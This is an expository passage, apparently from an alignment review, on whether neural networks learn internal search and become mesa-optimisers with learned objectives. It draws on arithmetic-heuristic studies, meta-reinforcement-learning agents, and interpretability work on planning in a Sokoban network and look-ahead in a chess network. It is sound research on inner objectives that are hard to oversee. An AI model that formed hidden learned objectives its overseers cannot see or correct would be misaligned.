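Arithmetic is a useful test of the preference for compactness because column addition is a familiar method that needs only a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. If training strongly favoured short descriptions, we might expect a language model with enough practice to learn something like it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four language models, with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, did arithmetic in a different way.

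They used causal interventions, swapping in activations from a different arithmetic problem, to find which parts of each model matter for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. If another neuron favoured answers ending in 8, the two together would make 158, 168 and 178 the most likely answers, and further rules could pick out 158. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this sort. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

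Switching off the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the sums that rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer, as expected if many weak rules vote. In one model, Pythia-6.9B, checked at intervals during training, the rules built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or that an algorithm was replacing them.

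The finding is compatible with the idea that training favours compactness. About 3,200 of Llama 3-8B's neurons handle the 501,501 additions of two whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, which is much more compact than memorising every sum. But the model uses many overlapping rules even though a shorter algorithm exists. A shortage of layers doesn't easily explain this, since carrying across three digits takes few steps and the model has 32 layers. A better explanation may be that training can reach the rules more easily, because each new rule improves some answers immediately, while half of an algorithm may improve none.

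Nikankin and colleagues caution that these models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn, and that a model that processes digits separately might learn something else. Arithmetic also isn't a planning task, so the result is evidence about algorithms and rules in general and only indirectly about search.

### What each side expects to matter

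The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The table compares their predictions about four features of a task or of training.

| Feature | Hubinger and colleagues, and Wentworth | Vendrov |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of situation | Favour search, because rules would have to cover them all | Not enough if the situations share regularities that rules can exploit |
| Few regularities | Favour search | Favour search |
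| Pressure towards short descriptions | Favours search, and training already exerts it to some extent | Would favour search, but gradient descent exerts little of it |
| Tight limits on computation | Work against search, though Wentworth thinks efficient search can cope | Work strongly against search |

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that search is more practical for a network that can carry information from one step to the next, because it has more time to compute. Training a network to predict what people will do may also encourage search, because people plan, and a network that can model planning might use the same machinery for its own plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to be less likely to learn search if engineers have already built one in, since a learned search would have less to do.

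In the graph experiments, it also matters whether training includes easy problems that reward the first pieces of a search, a factor that plays little part in the original arguments. Ordinary training data probably contains problems of many depths, but it also contains many regularities, which were enough to keep a network from learning a reliable search in Saparov and colleagues' experiments. Even so, networks trained on some puzzles and board games have shown signs of internal search.

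The predictions differ most for tasks that are varied but full of regularities, such as answering office email. They also differ on the effect of network size. Hubinger and colleagues expect a larger network to be more likely to contain a search, because it can represent more algorithms. A critic of their paper expected the reverse for chess, because a big enough network could store so many heuristics that it would no longer need anything like a tree search. Researchers could test this by training networks of increasing size on the same game and checking whether reliance on look-ahead rises or falls.

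## How a planner could develop out of heuristics

Hubinger and colleagues suspected that half of a search algorithm is useless, in which case gradient descent could not build a whole one step by step. Thane Ruthenis's essay on agency, the source of the platform-game agent, proposes a six-stage route in which each addition raises the agent's score before the next is added. Since nobody has observed the process, he warns that his story is "necessarily completely wrong in every way", and he hopes that the details and the order don't matter much. He is more confident about two claims behind it: that acting efficiently in a vast and varied environment requires the ability to learn any set of rules, and that this ability requires an inner process of optimisation.

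### From adjusting rules to trying things out

The agent starts with fixed rules, such as "jump when a projectile approaches". If its jump height varies from level to level, rules tuned to one height fail at another. The agent then scores better by checking how high it can jump and adjusting all its movement rules to match. Jump height is a single number, so the agent can learn a fixed formula for the adjustment during training. The only new structure it needs is a memory that carries the number from one time step to the next.

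Suppose that in some levels the jump command also fires a weapon. The agent can't just combine its rules for jumping with its rules for shooting, because it now has to avoid jumping near vases and avoid attacking enemies from under a spiked ceiling. Training could supply an adjustment for this case too, but ten level features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million. Ruthenis argues that the agent then has to make adjustments that training never supplied. For example, it tries the command, sees a vase break, and stops using the command near vases.

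At this stage, the agent needs a way to revise its rules while playing and a standard for judging which revisions are improvements. Ruthenis takes that standard to be the mesa-objective, so in his account the agent becomes a mesa-optimiser before it can plan.

The argument depends on how the features interact. If they interact only in pairs, a network could learn an adjustment for each pair, since ten features have only 45 pairs and twenty have 190. This is Vendrov's point about shared regularities. Trial and error becomes necessary only if many combinations need responses that don't follow from their parts.

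### From trial to planning

The agent may break something valuable or die while trying things out, so in the third stage it does part of the trial internally. It already knows not to jump under spikes and not to shoot near vases, so it can work out most of the rule for a command that makes it jump and shoot at once. This requires a rudimentary world-model that explicitly represents spikes, vases, and what jumping and shooting do to them. A generic model of platform levels is enough. The agent's weights stay fixed, so it has to store the result of the practice in its memory.

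*Value Formation* proposes a different origin for the world-model. In its account, each heuristic first learns only the part of the environment it responds to, so one circuit detects cats and another detects mice. The presence of a cat changes how likely a mouse is to be nearby, so a network that combines the two kinds of knowledge predicts better than one that keeps them separate. Combining them would help even if the rules of the game never changed.

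In the fourth stage, the agent has to deal with objects that combine, such as a boss enemy that wears poisoned spikes. Representing every part of every combination takes too much memory, so the agent treats each combination as one object with a few outward properties ("don't touch, don't land on") and drops the details of its parts. This requires a procedure for forming abstractions.

In the fifth stage, the agent acquires a set of basic concepts from which it can build any other. Ruthenis compares them to NAND gates, simple electronic components from which engineers can build any logic circuit. Such a set is useful when there is no limit to the kinds of objects and rules the agent might meet. It works only together with abstraction, because defining a concept using only the basic ones might take millions of them.

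Planning comes last, when the agent tests sequences of actions on a model of its present surroundings. This helps when small differences in action matter a great deal and a rule that is good on average isn't precise enough. For example, a jump may be safe from one tile and fatal from the next. This stage adds the situational model and a loop that generates and compares plans. Ruthenis also makes a separate prediction that the planner will gradually take control from the older heuristics.

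The stages may not occur in this order, because practising in imagination means finding a rule that works across many imagined levels, which seems harder than finding one sequence of moves for a single level. AlphaZero uses the reverse order, first searching from the current position and then training its rules on the results. But engineers built that search in, so AlphaZero doesn't show which would come first in a network that had to learn both.

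### Does the account explain the planner or rename it?

Ruthenis thinks a planner, like the rest of the agent, consists of heuristics. The planner's heuristics combine basic concepts into new ones, assemble world-models, translate goals into the terms of unfamiliar environments, and use world-models to train further heuristics. An agent could also model an agent like itself and use that model to find better heuristics for all of these tasks. He thinks a fixed working memory and the inability to alter the mind's basic features limit this kind of self-improvement in humans.

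He concedes that the claim is in some sense trivial. "Heuristic" here means something that takes in any environment and any goal and returns a well-trained rule, rather than a rule that maps a situation to an action or tells a search where to look. Such a heuristic is already close to general-purpose search by Wentworth's definition, so calling it a heuristic doesn't explain how it works. An explanation would have to show how a procedure for a few known adjustments turns into one for adjustments of any kind. Ruthenis gives a reason why the more general procedure would be useful (memorising becomes impractical), but he doesn't describe the steps between the two. *Value Formation* skips these steps and assumes that heuristics no longer suffice and that the training process "has just now built General-Purpose Search" into the agent.

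The claim still has some content, because it implies that planning ability has separate parts. An agent might be good at building models of new levels but bad at translating its goal into those models, and training might improve one ability without the other. An experimenter could test this by finding the activations that matter for handling an unfamiliar goal, disrupting them, and checking whether the agent still plans normally for familiar goals.

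### Agents that adapt without changing their weights

Researchers can test the first two stages by training an agent on many tasks, freezing its weights, and seeing whether it adapts to a new one. This training is called meta-reinforcement learning. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues used a recurrent network that received its previous action and reward as inputs and kept its activations from one attempt at a task to the next. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as two kinds of learning in one network, with slow learning that changes the weights across tasks and fast learning in the activations. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) explains that in a transformer, the record of past actions and rewards in the network's input replaces the recurrent memory.

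Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot machines with unknown payout rates. With ten machines and 100 pulls, their network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, which is provably optimal in a closely related setting. UCB1, a short formula that scores each machine on its results so far plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried, won 82.4 times. UCB1 does not compare plans or do anything else that resembles a search, so a network can adapt about this well without searching either.

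With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network scored 438.9 wins, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when researchers trained it to imitate that method. The network could therefore run a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found. The graph experiments showed the same gap.

The agents experiment because training counts the reward from several attempts at the same task. Suppose that testing an unknown object uses up one attempt but raises the agent's chance of success on each later attempt from 50% to 90%. Over two attempts, the agent averages 0.9 successes if it tests the object and 1.0 if it doesn't. Over three attempts, it averages 1.8 if it tests the object and 1.5 if it doesn't. An agent trained on single attempts would never learn to test the object.

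DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world where objects can transform each other. For example, a yellow sphere might vanish when it comes near a black cube and leave a purple cube behind. The agent often can't see these rules and has to discover them. The team trained AdA on a pool of up to 25 billion tasks and tested it on 1,000 others. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as fast as human players did.

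In one of these tasks, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. AdA tries different combinations until it finds the right one, then gathers those objects more efficiently on later attempts. Ruthenis had suggested that an agent with frozen weights experimenting on a new object would be a sign of his second stage, and AdA fits that description. The conditions the team found important are also consistent with his account. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, while networks with access to specific past moments succeeded. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on a pool of 200 million, and choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability also helped.

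One failure suggests a limit to AdA's adaptation. Humans solved a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in its world. AdA may be able to discover new combinations of familiar kinds of event but not new kinds of event, which would put it well short of the fifth stage.

These results support the behaviour Ruthenis describes in his second stage better than they support his explanation of it. He argues that an agent which adjusts its rules in unknown ways must contain a goal, because otherwise it couldn't tell which adjustments help. But Duan and colleagues' network receives its rewards as input, and AdA receives both its rewards and an encoding of its goal. Either could use a learned update rule ("do more of what preceded reward") and judge its adjustments by these inputs rather than by an internal goal. A stronger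 test would be whether an agent still adapts sensibly when nothing in its input indicates how well it is doing.

Adaptation can also look like planning but use a different mechanism. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to find hidden rewards in grids and branching mazes. It received a record of another agent's exploration of a new environment and had to give the best move from a certain place. In the grids, it scored close to the maximum after a record with a single reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves, and the shortcut often went through places missing from the record.

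Fang and Rajan examined how the network finds such shortcuts. It does part of the computation while it reads the record, stores the intermediate results alongside the memories, and retrieves them when it has to choose. A planner with a map would take the same shortcuts, but the network's method matched neither standard planning on a model nor standard learning of which moves lead to reward. The method resembles Ruthenis's third stage in that the agent prepares in advance and keeps the results in memory. The finding doesn't show that anything like the third stage would arise by trial and error, because Fang and Rajan trained the network on the correct moves.

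Recent work applies the same kind of training to language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) has a model write a reflection after each attempt at a task and rewards the reflection according to how well the next attempt goes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, such as Mastermind and mazes, where a strategy carried over unchanged would not work. These models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about strategy, so we can't tell from them whether planning develops out of heuristics.

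### Plans learned from other people

Elias Schmied doubts that planning grows out of reflexes even in humans. In *Social agency*, an essay he wrote in January 2023 and published three years later, he argues that human planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people pick up from each other. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants a certain cake and orders it well ahead, which he presents as the brain planning with its world-model. Schmied thinks the person has just learned from others to order food in advance, and notes that he likes cake too but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead.

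Schmied's main argument is about the timing of feedback. The cake arrives a week after the order, and he doesn't see how the brain's learning process could connect the two. Approval from other people comes much sooner, so it can teach behaviour whose results are far away. Over thousands of years, people whose habits led to success gained status, and others copied them. The habits that survived therefore look like the work of a planner, even if the people who have them never compare plans. Schmied adds that this fits how people behave, since few drug addicts make long-term plans to get drugs. He also says that when he observes his own thinking, he finds only simple patterns set off by whatever is on his mind.

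The argument from feedback is weaker than it looks. A world-model can learn separately that a shop confirms orders and that confirmed orders arrive. A planner can then combine these facts, so the world-model doesn't have to learn the whole sequence from one delayed result. People often learn such facts from others, but they can still use them to plan. If the bakery closes for the week before the party and someone moves the order to an earlier date without ever having seen anyone do so, copying is a poor explanation. Introspection doesn't settle whether someone is planning, because people may be unaware of a search that their brain carries out.

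AdA is a partial counterexample because it learned to experiment by reinforcement learning, without human examples to imitate. But its attempts last 10 to 40 seconds, with at most six per task in training, so it gets all its feedback on a task within about four minutes. Schmied accepts that people learn to handle their immediate surroundings without social help. His claim is about plans that take weeks or years, which AdA doesn't test.

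He also admits that he barely knows the relevant fields, and he thinks it would be absurd to deny that people ever plan for outcomes. For example, someone can imagine a dream job and work backwards from it. On balance, he thinks that some general planning exists and that people build it out of socially learned behaviour.

Schmied's account is more plausible for a model trained on human text than for humans. Such a model can skip Ruthenis's stages, because the text already contains finished abstractions, lists of subtasks and advice to check one's work. In a note added in 2026, Schmied says that language models pursue coherent goals in complicated coding tasks by imitating human patterns of planning, and that further training reinforces the patterns that work. He concludes that planning is much less likely to appear where it is neither in the data nor directly rewarded. He is also somewhat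 less worried about mesa-objectives, because he expects planning to happen visibly, so that training can give feedback on it directly.

The conclusion about mesa-objectives needs a further assumption. Imitation explains where a model's planning comes from, but the model might use an internal search to imitate written plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network that learns to predict human planners might use the same mechanism to make its own plans. An experimenter could test Schmied's other conclusion by removing written plans from a model's training text and checking whether later reinforcement learning still produces planning.

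### When reinforcement learning produces thinking

Schmied's picture of reinforcement selecting among patterns a model already has resembles a formal result in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025). Hanna and Corrado ask why an agent trained only on reward would learn to think, when thinking earns no reward and changes nothing in the world. By "thinking" they mean an action the agent chooses, such as writing a line of reasoning, not the computation inside its network.

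In their model, the agent is in a situation s and a thought state τ, and its policy depends on both. At each step it takes either an ordinary action, which can change the situation and earn reward, or a thought action, which changes only the thought state. Rewards are never negative, since otherwise the agent might think just to postpone a penalty. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so thinking reduces the value of later rewards.

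It follows that an optimal policy never thinks. If it reaches the right action after k thoughts, the delay multiplies the value by γᵏ, and the agent would do better to take that action immediately. Thinking can pay only while the policy is still imperfect. Let v(s, τ) be the reward the agent can expect from its current policy, and q(s, τ, a) the reward it can expect if it takes action a once and then returns to that policy. An exact training update makes the agent switch to thought state τ′ if

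γ × v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

This requires v(s, τ′) to be higher than v(s, τ), so the agent must already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one.

Suppose an exit lies three steps to the right and is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. In thought state 0, the agent always walks left, and in thought state 1, it always walks right. If it takes one step right in state 0, it then turns back and never arrives, so that step is worth 0. Switching to state 1 first is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, so the update trains the agent to think. Later updates train it to walk right in state 0 as well. Going straight to the exit is then worth 0.9², or 0.81, and the agent stops thinking. Hanna and Corrado show this happening in a corridor of ten positions, first near the exit and finally everywhere.

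Real agents may never reach that last stage, because no network can store the best action for every situation. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking might stay useful to an agent with limited capacity by letting it use its existing skills in new ways.

They also prove that thinking can make a task easier to learn. For example, an agent might have at least a 1% chance of stumbling on the goal in its usual thought state and at least a 20% chance in another. If it switches to the second state at least 10% of the time, its chance of finding the goal through the switch is at least 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Because this is more than 1%, it lowers an upper bound on how hard the task is to learn, under their assumptions.

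To see whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado gave 11 open models sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate steps in the prompt. The steps raised every model's accuracy, for example from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7b and from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the researchers wrote the steps themselves, with correct partial sums, and left the models only one addition to do. The experiment shows that a good thought state helps these models. It didn't test whether they sometimes reach such a state by themselves, which reinforcement learning also requires.

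In a second experiment, without language, Hanna and Corrado trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that wandered around a grid. Sometimes the agent output the letter A and went to the lower right corner, and sometimes it output B and went to the upper left. They then rewarded the transformer only for visiting both corners in that order. This task had its own letter, C, which the earlier training had left out. The transformer learned to output A, go to the first corner, output B and go to the second. A copy that couldn't output letters learned much more slowly, and networks without the earlier training never learned the task.

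The letters work like Schmied's copied behaviours. Each letter triggers a skill that the transformer learned by imitation, and reward teaches it only when to use each skill. Ruthenis's agent would also need such skills, and would have to get them from its earlier heuristics. But the transformer can learn when to output A without predicting where A will lead or comparing it with B. It carries out a two-part plan, but the result doesn't require a planner.

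## Search found inside game-playing networks

Because competent behaviour alone doesn't show that a network searches, researchers have looked for search inside two networks, one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and one that plays chess. In neither case did engineers build a search into the network itself. Four tests help to judge what the researchers found:

1. *Representation.* Do the network's activations carry information about future states or moves?
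2. *Causation.* Does changing that information change the network's choice in the expected way?
3. *Comparison.* Does the network weigh alternative plans against each other?
4. *Retargeting.* Can someone give the network a different goal and get competent plans for it?

The platform agent's jump rule could pass the first two tests without a planner, so the comparison test is needed to distinguish a search from a rule that uses a prediction. The retargeting test shows how close a search is to being general-purpose in Wentworth's sense.

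### Sokoban and a network without a planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 floor partly filled with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

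In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network design called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) and trained it on this game. The training was model-free, so the network had no built-in model to predict what a move does. It received an image of the level and a reward. In later experiments with the same design, the network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and lost 1 point for each box pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step.

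The network's memory consists of grids of numbers, called channels. Each grid has the same layout as the level, so each number belongs to one square. The network has three layers with 32 channels each. Before every move, it runs through all three layers three times, for nine layers of computation in sequence, and its memory carries over to the next move. Each update of a square mainly uses the 3 × 3 patch around it, so most information travels one square at a time.

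Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans, because it learned from relatively little data, coped with more boxes than it had trained on, and did better with extra time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that it solved 4.7% more levels when it received the opening position ten times before moving. The network also rivalled MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model. All of this evidence is about behaviour, though, and a large set of rules that takes several rounds of computation to settle might also benefit from extra time.

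### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC network that they had trained for 250 million steps. They guessed that a Sokoban planner would track two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished a level.

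They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square. These probes did far better than probes given the original input for the same square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved them very little, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the level, usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these arrows change from one round of computation to the next. Several routes grew at once, some forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets until they met. This is bidirectional search, which saves work for the same reason that splitting a plan at a midpoint does.

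The network replaced planned routes that wouldn't work. In one level, the shortest route led a box down into a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box and its target. The arrows followed this route at first, but within a few rounds switched to a longer one that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. When the researchers put a new wall across a planned route after the agent had started, the network formed a route around it.

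When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network changed its plan in three of the five examples they show. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. These examples are weak evidence of how often the network revises its plans, because they designed the levels to make planning easy to see.

### Changing the plan

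To test causation, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the solution. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

The researchers then edited the agent's activations by adding vectors that their probes had learned. They added the vector for "never" on squares along the short route. They also edited a single square at the start of the long route, adding the vector for the direction that leads into it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

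| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often in some conditions, and their success varied widely from one set to another, but the learned vectors did much better in every condition. The edit marked only the first step of the longer route, so the network had to fill in the rest. This makes the result better evidence of planning than if the edit had specified every move.

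### Time to think

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over these rounds, the decoded plan became a steadily better prediction of what the agent later did.

A further experiment tested whether the network uses the time to search deeper. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at the far end and another target at the entrance. A second box stood next to the entrance, and pushing it straight onto the nearest target blocked the corridor. If the network builds its plan backwards from the far end, one square at a time, the danger should take longer to appear in it when the corridor is longer. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares, and three when it was 14.

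In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew back from the far end, and the plan for the nearer box changed once the path reached the entrance. A learned rule against blocking corridors could explain why the agent avoids the mistake, but it wouldn't easily account for the agent needing more time in longer corridors.

The agent also takes extra time even when it isn't forced to stand still. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for a 2026 conference, shows it walking in cycles before it starts to push boxes. Half of these cycles begin within the first four steps of a level. The same group found in 2024 that the network's plan changes faster during such cycles.

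Every step reduces the score by 0.1 points, so a five-step pause reduces it by 0.5. The pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of earning the 10-point bonus by more than 5 percentage points. Walking in a cycle changes nothing in the level, so it works much like the thought actions in Hanna and Corrado's model.

### How routes grow, fail and compete

Probes show what a network stores but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the computation to individual weights in a DRC network they had trained for 2 billion steps. They could read the plan without probes because single channels represent a box moving in a particular direction. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from there.

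They counted 59 of the 96 channels as such path channels, whether for boxes, the agent or several directions combined. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this gap arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

The network builds a route in these channels in roughly the following way:

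1. *Start.* Weights that respond to the image mark a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. *Extend.* A kernel, which is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square, carries each mark one square further in the same direction. Some kernels work forward from boxes and others backward from targets. Weaker ones start a turn.
3. *Stop.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which keep a route from running through them. Targets and boxes produce them too, so that routes end in the right place.
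4. *Prune.* The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones. A negative value at a dead end therefore travels back along the route and erases it.
5. *Choose.* Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each direction's channel suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
6. *Act.* The network copies the box's route into channels for the agent's own path, extends that path to the box, and uses other channels to pick out the next move.

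A level with a misleading turn shows how these steps work together. The backward route from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the route continues straight, turns at a wall and then runs into another wall. This dead end produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and weakens the choice to go straight at the junction. Turning there then becomes the stronger option, and the new route connects with the one coming forward from the box.

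Suppressing the weaker direction would cause a problem if two boxes had to cross the same square at different times. The network avoids this by using separate channels for pushes up to about ten steps ahead and for pushes further ahead. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves into a short-term channel.

The account also holds up when the researchers interfere with single steps. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one within two moves, but both stayed active when the researchers cut the weights through which the two directions suppress each other. When they forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit on plans from 512 levels, and it stopped the erasing in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term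 ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values in short-term channels also being used for other purposes, such as choosing between directions.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the marks fade after 10 to 15 squares and the routes never connect. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2 made the marks last longer. The network could then solve one type of zigzag level on boards up to 25 × 25, having previously failed above 15 × 15. With a larger factor, the plan sometimes got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack.

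### Where the local rules become a search

Almost all of this consists of local rules. A rule such as "if the square to the left is marked for a push right, mark this one too" is no more complicated than "if a projectile approaches, jump". The network applies the same fixed weights across the whole board, and no part of it seems to store a list of candidate plans as A* does.

Together, the rules perform a search. The agent keeps several unfinished routes at once, and a dead end in one place can reverse a choice many squares away. It can find out that a route fails without pushing a box, using only computation and sometimes a few steps of pacing, so the search is what Demski calls selection.

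The network's preference for going straight before turning is a search heuristic, because it determines which route the network tries first but can be overruled. The extension kernels contain part of a generic world-model, since they encode where a push sends a box. The network is the best-described case of a planner built from simple learned pieces.

The pieces also suggest why training could reach this search, although Hubinger and colleagues suspected that half a search algorithm might be useless. A network that can extend a route by only two squares can already solve the easy parts of some levels, and each further square helps with a few more. In the star-graph experiments, by contrast, tracing half a branch gave no benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the mutual suppression between directions had appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, or less than 1%. They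 tracked certain weights rather than the agent's early behaviour, so this doesn't show whether behavioural heuristics came first.

The network clearly passes the tests of representation and causation, and it passes the test of comparison for routes of a single box. But much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way, and here the account is incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch. Small changes to an obstacle can also change which route the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

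The network also compares routes in an unusual way. To test whether it prefers short routes, the researchers set up its memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both needed two more squares to reach the target, but the shorter one when the longer route needed three and the shorter still needed two. So it favours a route that connects early and strongly. It usually chooses short routes because they connect sooner, although nothing in the path channels measures length.

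Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and therefore that mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. They regard the values in the path channels as a learned measure of how good each move is, but note that it omits the reward's penalty of 0.1 per step. The network performs the search that the 2019 definition requires, but the explicitly represented objective is harder to find. The path-channel values serve as both the plan and its score, and the preference for short routes exists only in the timing. Whether this counts as an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

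Sokoban and DRC also suit each other unusually well, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, and boxes and targets give a search obvious places to start and end. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more separately trained DRC networks, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke but doesn't show that it holds for other designs.

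For most other agents, the evidence is closer to what Guez and colleagues had in 2019. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to find food and water and avoid predators in a large simulated world, where the agents could see only a small part of their surroundings. The agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to food sites they had found. The researchers call this "planning-like" behaviour. They also trained decoders to predict an agent's future position from its activations. Successful decoding would meet the test of representation, but a fixed habit of returning to known places could also make future positions predictable.

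### Look-ahead in a chess network

When the chess program Leela's policy network plays without tree search, any look-ahead has to happen in one pass through its 15 layers. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter what it computes about a single square.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the chess network Leela uses future moves. They selected about 22,000 puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and that Leela solves but a weaker network tends to get wrong. They chose these puzzles because simple patterns are less likely to be enough to solve them.

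Suppose a knight gives check on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook then mates on h3. Chess players would call this two moves, but the researchers count each side's moves separately in their experiments, so the rook's move is the third. The square h3 may be empty at the start, and it matters mainly because the rook will give mate there.

In their first experiment, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that spoiled the correct move for Leela but had little effect on the weaker network's output. In the example, they might add an enemy bishop that guards h3. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position, a method called activation patching. If patching h3 makes Leela much less likely to choose the knight's check, Leela was using information stored there. Across the puzzles, patching the square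 where the third move lands had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers.

The second experiment tested an attention head in layer 12 that passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first (from h3 to g6 in the example). When Jenner and colleagues switched off only this connection, the network gave the correct move a markedly lower probability. The head therefore carries information about a later move back to the choice of the current one.

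In the third experiment, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move. The probe first had to identify the square where that move lands from the activations at the square of the first move, and then identify the square where the piece starts. The activations contained enough information to decode the move.

These results pass the tests of representation and causation for the selected puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects, in puzzles where the network finds the correct move and then overrides it. It is less clear how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, because the puzzles were selected in a way that favoured look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues add that chess may also favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

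They also say that they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, since they studied only one line in each position. The network could have learned common tactical patterns that include the final mating square, in which case it would represent the third move without having tried out any other. Unlike the work on Sokoban, the experiments don't identify the steps by which the network arrives at the line.

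### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes the opponent's moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. The probes were less accurate for later moves. Their accuracy for the seventh was low, but still higher than with an untrained network. Replacing the activations for the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

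The results depended heavily on which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles like the example above, where the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move lands elsewhere. Interfering with the head lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73 in these puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 80% to about 66%. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The mechanism also depended on whether the line ends in checkmate.

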